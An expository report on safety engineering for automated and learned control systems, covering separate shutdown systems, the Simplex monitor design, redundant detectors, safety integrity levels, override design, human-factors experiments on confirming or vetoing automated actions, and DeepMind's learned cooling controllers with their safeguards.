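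Nuclear engineers have gone further in separating safety systems from control systems. *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2012) describes the Darlington nuclear power station in Ontario, where the control software has more than 500,000 lines of code and the shutdown systems have about 30,000 to 40,000. The control software has to keep a constantly changing chain reaction stable at maximum power. The shutdown software mostly compares measurements with fixed limits, and it normally completes any shutdown it starts.

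Wassyng and colleagues admit that lines of code are a crude measure of complexity. They argue that the effort of verifying a program grows exponentially with its size, so engineers can analyse a small shutdown program with a mathematical rigour that they can't apply to the control program. Separation also simplifies maintenance, since a change to the control software can't accidentally alter the shutdown logic. Separation matters even more for a learned model, because retraining can change its behaviour in ways that nobody can see by reading its code.

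The main objection to keeping the safeguard separate from the controller is cost. According to Wassyng and colleagues, manufacturers have pressed to combine the two systems to save parts. Full separation is also difficult in some machines. A car's automatic braking has to work with its throttle, and the two may share processors and cables. A separate system may lack information that the controller has. The mixer's oil pressure switch works without the camera, but it can't detect a worker.

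### The Simplex design

An engine's safeguard can usually wait to act until oil pressure falls below a limit, but a heavy vehicle's safeguard must act early enough to keep the vehicle from hitting a wall. Some machines also need more than a power cut to reach a safe state. Run-time assurance addresses both problems with a monitor that switches from a complex controller to a simpler one before the machine reaches a state from which it can't recover.

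The best-known version is the Simplex design of the computer scientist Lui Sha. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha introduces the idea with the example of sorting a list. A fast but unverified program sorts the items, and a small verified program checks the result. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead, so the answer is correct whatever mistakes the fast program makes.

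Checking a machine command is harder, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the best one. Sha's monitor checks only whether the machine would still be stable after carrying out the command. It rejects commands that might make the machine unstable and allows the rest. His example is the Boeing 777, which has two controllers, neither of them a learned model. The normal controller is sophisticated, and the other is a simpler one based on the control laws of the 747, which engineers had used for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in a state that the simpler one can handle.

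*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines that region. A state is admissible if it meets all safety limits. The recoverable states, R, are the admissible states from which the simple controller can keep the machine inside R. Let x′ be the state predicted after one more control step under the complex controller's command. In the form of the rule given in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor switches to the simple controller if

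x′ ∉ R

which means that x′ lies outside R.

A driverless truck that approaches a wall shows how this works. If its brakes can slow it by *a* metres per second every second, it needs v² / (2a) metres to stop from speed *v*. With v′ and d′ as the predicted speed and distance from the wall, the monitor switches if

v′² / (2a) > d′

Suppose the truck is 7 metres from the wall, moving at 5 metres a second, the braking rate *a* is 2 metres per second squared, and the controller issues a command every tenth of a second. If the controller commands constant speed, the truck will be 6.5 metres from the wall at the next step and need 6.25 metres to stop, so the monitor allows the command. If the controller commands an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the truck will be 6.49 metres away at the next step, moving at 5.2 metres a second, and need 6.76 metres to stop. The monitor therefore rejects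 the command and has the simple controller apply the brakes now, while the truck can still stop in time.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which the complex controller was a person. In May 2016, the student pilot of an F-16 fighter lost consciousness in a turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, levelled the wings, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system uses a fixed manoeuvre and no learned model. Asking for confirmation would have been useless because the only person on board was unconscious. The rescue shows that the design can work, but one case is not enough to estimate how often it fails.

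The monitor also needs a rule for when to return control to the complex controller. If it does this as soon as the machine is back inside the region, the complex controller may immediately drive the machine out again, and control will keep switching between the two controllers. Hobbs and colleagues note that this can wear out equipment and make interventions feel abrupt. A latched design keeps the simple controller in charge until a separate condition is met, such as that a minimum time has passed or an operator has approved the return.

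The weakness of Simplex is that engineers must know the recoverable region. Jäger and colleagues point out that a region drawn too large is unsafe, while one drawn too small makes the monitor switch too early. Suppose the floor is wet and the truck's brakes achieve only half the expected deceleration. The monitor is still set for a stopping distance of 6.25 metres from 5 metres a second, but the truck now needs 12.5. If it starts braking 6.25 metres from a wall, it hits the wall at about 3.5 metres a second. Engineers could avoid this by setting the monitor for a wet floor at all times, but on a dry floor the truck would then brake at twice the necessary distance.

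Jäger and colleagues calculate regions for different conditions in advance, and their monitor selects among them during operation. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof that the backup controller is safe with checks during operation, so even a neural network can serve as the backup. These checks may take too long on a small onboard computer. Neither method helps if the monitor lacks the hazard's location. A map can supply the location of a wall, but workers have to be detected, and if a learned model does the detecting, the model's errors will carry over to the monitor.

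The monitor can also fail. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the operating system crashes and stops the monitor or the simple controller, the system loses that protection. Running the monitor and simple controller on separate hardware from the complex controller reduces this risk.

### Two detectors and one decision

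Adding a second detector can reduce missed hazards or increase them, depending on how the system combines the two outputs. Suppose each detector misses 1% of hazards and their mistakes are independent. If either detector can stop the machine, a hazard gets through only when both miss it, which has a chance of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. If the machine stops only when both detect the hazard, a miss by either one lets it through, and the chance is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, almost double that of a single detector.

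False stops change in the opposite direction. The mixer's camera raised a false alarm in 0.01% of checks, and ten million checks included 100 hazards. The table gives the expected results if every detector performs like that camera.

| Arrangement | Share of hazards missed | Missed stops | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1% | 1 | 1,000 |
| Either of two may stop | 0.01% | 0.01 | 2,000 |
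| Both of two must agree | 1.99% | 1.99 | 0.1 |
| Any two of three may stop | 0.03% | 0.03 | 0.3 |

Letting either detector stop the machine prevents more injuries than requiring both to agree, but it does not always lower the total expected harm from missed and false stops. If a missed stop is 100 times as bad as a false one, the total harm is equivalent to about 2,000 false stops when either detector can stop the machine and about 200 when both must agree. The totals are equal when a missed stop is roughly 1,000 times as bad. Requiring two of three detectors to agree greatly reduces both kinds of error, so a third detector is attractive where engineers can afford one.

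These figures depend on independence, and real detectors often fail for the same reason. Steam can hide a worker from two cameras at once. Let *p* be each detector's miss rate and *β* the share of its misses that come from a cause that affects both detectors. If either detector may stop the machine, the combined miss rate is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If *p* is 1% and *β* is 10%, this gives about 0.11%, eleven times the figure for independent detectors. If *β* is 50%, it gives 0.5%, so the second detector only halves the misses. Shared causes also reduce the benefit of requiring both detectors to agree. If a tenth of false alarms affect both, the number of false stops rises from 0.1 to about 100.

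Two copies of the same neural network are therefore a poor pair. Even two different networks may fail together if they were trained on similar pictures, because both sets of pictures will include few examples of the same unusual postures or clothing. Wassyng and colleagues warn that separation alone does not prevent shared design errors and that diversity is also needed. On the mixer, a camera and a hatch switch make a better pair than two cameras because steam does not affect the switch.

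### Safety integrity levels

How reliable a protective function must be depends on the harm it prevents and how often it has to act. IEC 61508, the general international standard for the safety of electrical and programmable systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that has to act no more than once a year, each level limits the probability that the function fails when needed. For a function that acts more often or continuously, each level limits the hourly rate of dangerous failures.

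| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

If a dangerous overpressure occurs once a year and a SIL 2 valve protects against it, an accident should happen less than once in 100 years.

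The hourly SIL limits apply to the camera because workers lean into the mixer far more than once a year. If someone does so once an hour, a camera that misses 1% of hazards will have 0.01 dangerous failures an hour, which is 1,000 times the highest rate that SIL 1 allows. The same miss rate would be on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2 under the limits for safeguards needed no more than once a year.

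A better network would reduce the gap, but its developers would have to prove the improvement. At 95% confidence, showing a miss rate below 1% takes about 300 hazards caught in a row, and showing a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Showing fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour would take about 30 million hours without one, or about 3,400 years on one machine. Engineers rarely face this problem with a relay or a valve, because they can combine the known failure rates of its parts with an analysis of the design.

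The standard also requires a disciplined development process, since testing alone does not reveal every design error. Engineers normally start with a written specification and check the code against it. The National Academies explain that for a learned component, the training examples take the place of a specification. These examples are always incomplete, because no one can collect every possible picture of a worker at a hatch. Formal proofs exist only for narrow properties and do not scale to large networks, so testing remains the main evidence.

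The test results may not hold in use. The National Academies conclude that the validity of learned components depends on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment, in particular that the training data varied in every way that will matter later. They cite a program that distinguished bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. They also describe a learned controller that beat the Swiss drone racing champion by half a second. After a small change to the course, human champions easily beat it. This example comes from racing, not safety testing, but it shows that good performance can depend on conditions the designers did not think of as limits.

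A learned model's misses also differ from random breakdowns because they can recur under the same conditions. If the network fails to recognise a worker in grey overalls against a grey floor, it may fail every time that worker appears. An average miss rate of 1% could then mean almost no risk for most employees and a very high risk for one of them.

The National Academies propose that developers set separate accuracy targets for each kind of situation, so that good results in common cases do not hide poor ones in rare cases. They also propose that the model output an estimate of its uncertainty, and that another detector, itself imperfect, raise an alarm when an input is unlike the training data. They recommend that the system act on uncertainty. For example, if a vehicle's cameras can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, the vehicle should slow down while it moves closer and gathers more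 information, which is useful even if the object turns out to be harmless.

For the mixer, it is practical to assign the required integrity level to the hatch switch and safety relay, and to treat the camera as extra protection. Kim and colleagues did something similar when they kept the robots' built-in collision stop. This approach works only if a simple device can detect the hazard. No switch can detect a pedestrian stepping into the road, so a car's developers must still rely partly on learned perception for safety.

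### Overrides, lost links and power failures

An override lets a person make the final decision, but its effect depends on what it cancels. Anyone near the mixer should be able to stop it, but far fewer people should be able to suppress an automatic stop, because a colleague could lose an arm if they make a mistake. MAN's engine control unit has an emergency stop button and an input for a second button elsewhere. On a Wärtsilä engine, the shutdown override depends on the application.

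Auto GCAS has unusually detailed safeguards. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the pilot can interrupt a recovery, start one manually, switch the system off, or choose a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying. The system notifies the pilot when a recovery starts and ends, and records data about each one. Its designers ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". This order proved critical to pilots' acceptance, even though it puts the system's main purpose last. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off.

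The designers therefore studied when a recovery annoys pilots. In 1995, test pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the results that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds left. Waiting that long reduces false recoveries, but it leaves little room for errors in the terrain map and means the pilot must be able to interrupt with one quick action.

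A quick override matters just as much in a car. If a car brakes for no reason at 6 metres per second squared and the driver needs 1.5 seconds to cancel the braking, the car slows by 9 metres per second, or about 32 kilometres per hour. An override that involves a touchscreen menu would come too late to prevent a rear-end collision.

An override should usually expire. If an operator means to turn off the mixer's camera stop for ten minutes because of glare but forgets to restore it, the mixer could run without that protection for a whole eight-hour shift. For short tasks, a key that works only while someone holds it prevents this. On a ship in a storm, however, an override that expired could let the engine stop near the shore, so repeated reminders may be safer than automatic expiry.

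The system should record who used the override, when, and which limit they cancelled. These records can help an investigation and reveal a badly chosen limit. If operators regularly cancel the same stop at sunrise, the engineers should check the camera before assuming the operators are at fault.

If the link to the machine has failed, a model can't stop it and a person can't override anything. The slow-down and stop messages that some mining machines accept from outside systems have the same problem. If the mixer runs until a stop command arrives, a broken cable is indistinguishable from an all-clear. It is safer to let the mixer run only while it keeps receiving a repeated signal. Hobbs and colleagues recommend monitoring for such a "heartbeat" from each component. When the signal stops, the PLC stops the blades. Every brief loss of connection can then cause a false stop, so the engineers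 have to choose how long the PLC waits.

The right response to a failure depends on the machine. MAN's safety system shuts the engine down if both speed sensors fail, because nothing else would detect an overspeed. Auto GCAS does not start a recovery when one of its supporting systems has failed, because with faulty navigation data it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

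Power failures raise a similar choice. A stop device that needs electricity to act cannot stop an engine in a blackout, while one that needs electricity to stay open stops the engine in every blackout. Wärtsilä's redundant power supply makes either failure less likely. The controller restarts when the power returns. Wypior says in *The Top 20 Secure PLC Coding Practices. Part 17* that engineers should define in advance whether its outputs switch on, switch off or keep their previous state. For the mixer, the outputs should switch off and stay off until someone has looked inside, because a worker may have opened the hatch during the blackout to find out why the blades had stopped.

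## Experiments on people who confirm, veto or override

The person who looks into the mixer's tub before a restart is also a safeguard and, like the camera, makes errors. The cost comparison between asking a person first and acting immediately used invented rates for such errors. Researchers have measured how people respond, mostly in simulators with pilots, drivers or students. The automation in these experiments usually followed a fixed program or script, so the results are about human errors, not those of learned models.

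### Pilots who consented to bad proposals

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested confirmation before action with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight descents while air traffic control sent clearances, which are instructions on matters such as altitude and route. The pilots had to decide whether to allow the actions that the cockpit automation proposed. Every descent contained a different conflict that should have made them refuse or step in.

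*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999), an earlier paper on the same problem, separated goal conflicts from implementation conflicts. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong. It may break another rule of the flight or be impossible, such as an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. The mixer's operator would face a similar conflict if a screen showed "slow to 250 rpm" for approval while the blades were turning at 200. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is sound, but the automation does more or less than the pilot expects, or carries it out in an unexpected way.

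The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They did worst on implementation conflicts, above all when the automation did more than they expected.

*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) gives an example of such an extra action. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude limits stored for the approach, because those limits may no longer apply. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to follow the limits. Pilots often overlook the deletion because they check only the indications they expect to change. An operator who approves "resume mixing" would likewise check that the blades are turning, and might not notice that the program had also reset the speed from 200 to 350 rpm.

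According to Olson, people under time pressure use less information, or use it more superficially, and tend to stick to one strategy. Giving operators five seconds to approve a stop may therefore reduce late answers but increase wrong ones.

Olson's 1999 dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, reports that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation both contributed to poor detection. A pilot who trusts the controller has less reason to question a clearance. The effect of low trust in the automation is more surprising, because distrust ought to make people check more. One possible explanation is that pilots who distrust a system use it less and so know less about how it behaves.

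With at most 30 pilots per conflict, a measured miss rate of about half would be uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way, so the results are more reliable for ranking the conflicts than for estimating the miss rate of each. Conflicts were also far more common than in ordinary flying. If that made the pilots suspicious, pilots on routine flights would miss more conflicts.

### Making approval less automatic

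Having people enter part of a proposal themselves can make them read it. Olson describes a 1999 simulator study in which an automated system loaded each clearance directly into the flight computer. Pilots with this system knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice an order to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they intervened late or looked for a fault in the autopilot.

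Manual entry can introduce errors, and typing mistakes are a common reason why aircraft depart from their clearances. Manual entry also takes time, so on the mixer an extra step suits a restart but not a stop. For example, the restart button could be beside the hatch, so that the operator has to walk there and can look into the tub. They may still not look, but they are much less likely to if the approval button is in a distant control room.

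A display can also hide the information that a person needs. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page showing an error still missed it among many similar-looking numbers. A record that an operator opened the camera picture before approving a command would therefore be weak evidence that the operator checked it properly. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a set of case studies from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), similarly concludes from Airbus and Boeing cockpits that interfaces contribute to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automatic system, even among highly trained pilots.

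Automation bias can lead people to fail to act because the system has raised no alarm, or to follow a wrong recommendation. In another study Olson mentions, pilots often accepted risky routes from a planning aid that did not account for where a storm was heading. The aid's calculations were too complex for the pilots to check in full, so their authority to refuse a route was of limited use. A request for confirmation should therefore include the facts that could make the proposal wrong. For a speed change on the mixer, these are the current speed, the new speed, the fill level and anything else the program will change at the same time.

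### Performance as the system does more

The order to descend to a higher altitude suggests that people lose track of a machine when a system takes over part of their work. Jamieson and Skraaning discuss a meta-analysis of 18 experiments on this effect. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it handled more of the four steps of a task (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) or did more within one of them.

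Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis ranked each experiment's conditions by degree of automation and by results, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. The value is 1 if the measure rose with each increase in automation, −1 if it fell with each increase, and 0 if there was no consistent direction.

| Measure | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
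|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and the person took over | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |

More automation generally meant better results while it worked and worse results after it failed. The evidence on workload was weaker, narrowly missing the usual threshold for statistical significance. Rank correlations show only the direction and consistency of an effect, so a company can't use them to estimate how many seconds or errors an extra degree of automation would add.

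The trade-off appeared greatest where the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the value for normal operation rose to 0.68 and the value for breakdowns fell to −0.90. But only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, so the second figure is much less reliable than it looks. A plausible reason for the pattern is that people who choose an action themselves have to think about the state of the machine.

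The difference between showing information and proposing an action also matters for confirmation before action. An operator who sees on a screen that a worker is at the hatch must decide what to do, while one who sees "stop the mixer" and an approve button only has to agree. Approving a proposal is quicker, but the experiments suggest that operators who work this way would be less ready to run the mixer themselves if the program failed.

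Even so, leaving the final decision to a person can help. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) compared three versions of a combat flying task: fully manual, fully automated, and one in which the computer found and identified the target but the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Steering was least accurate in the manual version. On a separate monitoring task, people responded faster when they kept the final decision than under full automation, though this result does not measure how good their decisions about the weapon were.

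### Vetoes and overrides

Action with veto gives a person less to do than confirmation, but makes it harder to decide when to intervene. Aviation researchers call this arrangement management by exception. Dekker and Woods studied it in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* by explaining the rules of a proposed system to working controllers, pilots and dispatchers. In that system, aircraft would choose more of their own flight paths and the controller would step in only when necessary. The participants faced a dilemma, because an early intervention was hard to justify when nothing had yet gone wrong and a late one was hard to carry out.

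The mixer's operator would have the same problem with a ten-second veto. After two seconds, the operator might not be able to tell whether the object on the screen is a sack or a worker, and the ten seconds may run out before the picture is clear. An operator in doubt will probably let the stop go ahead. If that happens every time, the veto delays real stops without preventing any false ones.

A veto is safe only if people can tolerate the action the system takes when nobody objects, even if that action is a mistake. Slowing or stopping a mixer by mistake usually does little harm. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* describes a case in which the automatic action was lethal. During the war in Iraq, operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system had ten seconds to veto a solution proposed by the computer. They lacked training, and their displays were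 confusing and often wrong. The system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three pilots.

*Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems* (Tessier and Dehais, 2012) reports an experiment at ISAE, a French aerospace institute, in which the operator of a vehicle came into conflict with its automation. Operators persisted with what they were already doing, and their attention narrowed. An operator whose mixer keeps stopping might likewise keep pressing "restart" to override the stops without looking for their cause.

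The design of an override affects whether people can use it. In a study of airline pilots that Olson cites, more than 75% of the reported problems with overriding automation came from reprogramming it, not from taking manual control. The figure is based on pilots' own reports rather than measured failures, but it supports the case for a physical switch over a menu.

### Acting on an alarm and trusting silence

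*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, distinguishes two ways people can depend on an alarm system. Compliance is the tendency to act when an alert sounds, and reliance is the tendency not to act while there is none. In principle, frequent false alarms should reduce compliance, and frequent misses should reduce reliance. If a system has many false alarms but never misses a hazard, its operator should check each alarm carefully and do something else the rest of the time.

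Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people behave like this. They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The students had to press a key when the gauge's value left a permitted range. After 20 practice trials, they completed 80 trials of 30 seconds each, and the value went out of range in half of them. One group worked without help. The other three had an aid that spoke a warning, and knew in advance whether it was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. Both imperfect aids were right in 60% of trials.

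| Aid | Failures it announced | False alarms | Participants' d′ | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 | 2.04 | 1.91 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 | 2.61 | 0.88 s |

Here d′ measures how well the students told failures from normal readings. Those whose aid gave false alarms did worse than those with no aid, although their aid signaled every failure. They accepted 93% of the true alarms and 35% of the false ones. They took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, probably because they checked the gauge first, while the group with the perfect aid took 0.41 seconds. Students whose aid missed some failures accepted every alarm it gave, taking 0.37 seconds to respond.

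The false alarms also affected reliance. Since this aid never missed a failure, its users could safely have ignored the gauge until the aid gave an alarm. But before any alarm, their error in the joystick task averaged 243, compared with roughly 100 to 130 in the groups with a perfect aid or none, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. The group with the miss-prone aid averaged 182, which was not statistically significantly different from 243. With only about eight people in each group, the experiment could have failed to detect a moderate difference.

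Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms do more damage than misses partly because they are easier to notice. A person who checks the gauge sees at once that an alarm was false, but may not notice a miss. False alarms may then lead the person to regard the whole system as unreliable, without distinguishing between its errors. The many interruptions may also have disrupted the joystick task.

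When the miss-prone aid stayed silent during a failure, the students went along with it only 5% of the time, because they were watching the gauge themselves. There may be nobody watching the mixer to make up for the camera's misses, so the result doesn't mean that its designers should accept more missed stops to avoid false ones. False alarms do most of their harm through the person who has to judge them, so they matter more when a person must confirm a stop than when the system stops the mixer at once. If the mixer's operator accepted the same shares of true and false alarms as these students, stopping at once would be slightly better than asking first, at the earlier figures of 9% real alarms and a 100-to-1 cost ratio.

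### The time drivers need to take back control

Joystick experiments measure responses from people who are already doing the task, whereas drivers of partly automated cars may be watching a film with their hands off the wheel when they need to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined results from 129 experiments with a total of 4,556 participants. Take-over time was measured from a request to take over, or from the appearance of a hazard on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

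The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45. Both figures were calculated from the averages of 520 experimental conditions, not from the times of individual drivers. Those averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and much of the variation comes from the task. People took 0.87 seconds on average in an experiment where they had to brake for a bright red stop sign, and 19.8 seconds in one that gave them a 60-second countdown. Drivers who have plenty of time tend to use it, so a long takeover time does not prove that a driver could not have taken over faster.

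Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiments, which isolates the effect of a single change.

| Change in conditions | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Driver holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Driver's eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound instead of only by display | −1.41 s |

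The figures for closed eyes and for sound come from five or fewer experiments each. The comparison with sound is still useful for designing confirmation screens, because an operator who is looking elsewhere won't see a silent message.

Average takeover times aren't enough to set a safe waiting time. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) point out that individual drivers may have taken much longer than the means, and that collisions happen at the extremes of the distribution. In the countdown experiment, the standard deviation between drivers was 9.3 seconds, nearly half the mean. If takeover times with a mean of 2.72 seconds had the same relative spread and followed a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, one driver in 100 would need about 7 seconds or more. At 30 metres a second, a car travels 82 metres in the average time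 and about 210 metres in 7 seconds.

These takeover times don't apply directly to an operator who approves a stop. An operator with a finger on the button doesn't have to find a steering wheel and pedals, but may need longer to judge an unclear picture. The experiments also measured when drivers first acted, not whether they acted correctly, so a driver who swerved into the next lane after one second would have a short takeover time.

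Another unknown is how many drivers are looking at the road when the request comes. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on partial automation as mixed. Some experiments found a marked increase in glances away from the road. Some found that partial automation moved mental workload away from a suitable level, while others found workload similar to that of manual driving. Designers therefore shouldn't assume that people who are supposed to supervise a machine are watching it.

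### Students in a simulator and operators who wait a year

In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, each student met 40 real failures in 40 minutes. An operator who sees one real alarm a year would need 40 years to see as many. The students' screen also flashed green or red after every trial to show whether they had been right, whereas an operator who rejects an alarm may never learn whether that was correct.

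In the takeover experiments, drivers were a second faster the second time they had to take over, so averages that include repeated trials underestimate how long people would take to respond to their first real alarm. Long waits probably make responses worse. According to Olson, people monitor automation poorly when they have too little to do, because they get bored.

These results may not apply to professionals, because 14 of the 18 experiments on degrees of automation used students and only three used experts. The experts showed the same trade-off between normal operation and breakdowns, but three experiments are too few to rule out a considerable difference between experts and students. The Boeing 757 pilots are better evidence that training does not remove the problem, since they were qualified on the aircraft and still missed many conflicts.

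Jamieson and Skraaning have a more fundamental objection. They doubt that experimental data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because complex systems behave in ways that don't follow from simple ones. They would rather derive design principles from accumulated observations. Their objection is strong against carrying over numbers, such as assuming that a plant's operators will approve 35% of false alarms because a group of students did. It is weaker against findings that recur across different tasks and people, such as the tendency to cope worse with a breakdown after the automation has done more of the work.

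A company could measure its own operators by staging a hazard without warning, once for each person. If 30 operators all responded correctly, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. As with the camera, showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 operators with no failures, and most plants have fewer operators than that. Repeating the drill with the same 30 people would produce more data, but the repeats would not test how people respond after a year without an alarm.

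## Tests of language models and learned controllers on industrial equipment

### Data-centre cooling, from advice to direct control

The automation in most of those experiments was scripted, but Google's staff worked with a learned model that proposed changes to the settings of cooling equipment in real data centres. This equipment includes pumps, chillers and cooling towers, and a command that sets how hard one of them runs is a speed command.

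*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the first version of the cooling system. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a group of neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict the ratio of a data centre's total energy use to that of its computers. Two more groups predicted the temperature and pressure over the next hour, to make sure that the proposed actions would not break an operating limit. Managers decided whether to carry out each recommendation, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). Evans and Gao reported that the system cut the energy used for cooling by 40%.

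Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that operators found the recommendations too much work to carry out and supervise, and asked whether the savings were possible without that work. The next version removed the managers' part in the process, and the program now sends new commands to the site every five minutes without waiting for approval. The demand on operators' attention made only a small difference in the mixer calculation, but it was decisive here because the requests never stopped.

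Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. The program estimates its uncertainty about each possible action and drops those with low confidence. It checks the rest against limits set by the operators, and the local control system checks the chosen commands again against its own limits. The system monitors continuously for broken limits, and the cloud program stays in constant communication with the site. If the program breaks a limit, control passes automatically to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to avoid abrupt changes to the equipment. The site's older rules remain available as a backup, and a human override takes precedence over the program's commands.

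Operators who turn off AI control return the data centre's cooling to the older rules, since the computers would overheat if it stopped. A data centre therefore needs a second controller that can keep the equipment running, whereas a mixer can be made safe by stopping it.

The savings under direct control were 12% at the start and about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao had kept the program within a narrower operating range, accepting smaller savings in return for reliability. This may partly explain why the savings were below the 40% reported in 2016, but the two figures use different measures. The later one compares energy per unit of cooling with the site's past performance. Both posts come from the companies that built the system, and neither says how many times an operator or the automatic failover ended AI control, so readers can't check the claim that it ran safely.

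The Star's *Can AI clean up one of the dirtiest corners of the corporate world?* (2022) reported that DeepMind's algorithms were still adjusting Google's data centres and that Google had begun to offer a similar service to cloud customers. Former Google engineers had also founded Phaidra to sell such software to power plants and other industrial sites. The savings may not carry over to those sites. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator can achieve.

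### How a learned controller chose safe settings in two other buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a related system in far more detail. DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane ran it on the chillers of a university campus and of a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The system used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of past actions which ones earn the most reward, in this case for low energy use.

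Every five minutes the program read 50 measurements and chose 12 values. Some of these switched equipment on or off and others set targets such as a water temperature, so the program's output included stop commands as well as changes in how hard the machines ran. It first drew 100,000 combinations that lay within fixed limits. For each one, a group of neural networks predicted the energy use and 24 other quantities, such as the highest reading that a sensor would reach in the period ahead. The program kept a combination only if every one of those quantities satisfied a rule of the form

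μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the average of the networks' predictions, σ is their standard deviation, u is the limit, and α sets how cautious the program is. Suppose the water must stay below 12°C, the average prediction is 11.5°C and α is 1. If the networks' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.4°C, the sum is 11.9°C and the combination passes. If the standard deviation is 0.6°C, the sum is 12.1°C and the program discards it, although the average prediction is the same.

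This makes disagreement among the networks a reason for caution, but it can't reveal an error they all share. The networks had the same design and learned from the same data, though in different orders and from different random starting values. If the data contain no heatwave, they could all wrongly predict 11.5°C during one. Luo and colleagues say it was impossible to guarantee that future measurements would stay within limits, and that small violations were acceptable. That is reasonable when a violation makes a shop slightly too warm, but a limit that keeps a worker's arm out of moving blades needs an interlock that doesn't rely on a forecast.

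The program also experimented to collect useful data. With a set probability, it favoured combinations within the limits whose energy use it could predict less well. Some of these experiments would look like mistakes to an operator who had to confirm each command, and rejecting them would slow the learning.

Two more safeguards were outside the networks. The building's management system checked every command and could change it before passing it on. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the program returned control to the building's existing rules when none of its possible actions was safe. Luo and colleagues measured the savings by alternating daily between the program and those rules, so that both ran in similar weather. The program used about 9% less energy than the rules on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use building.

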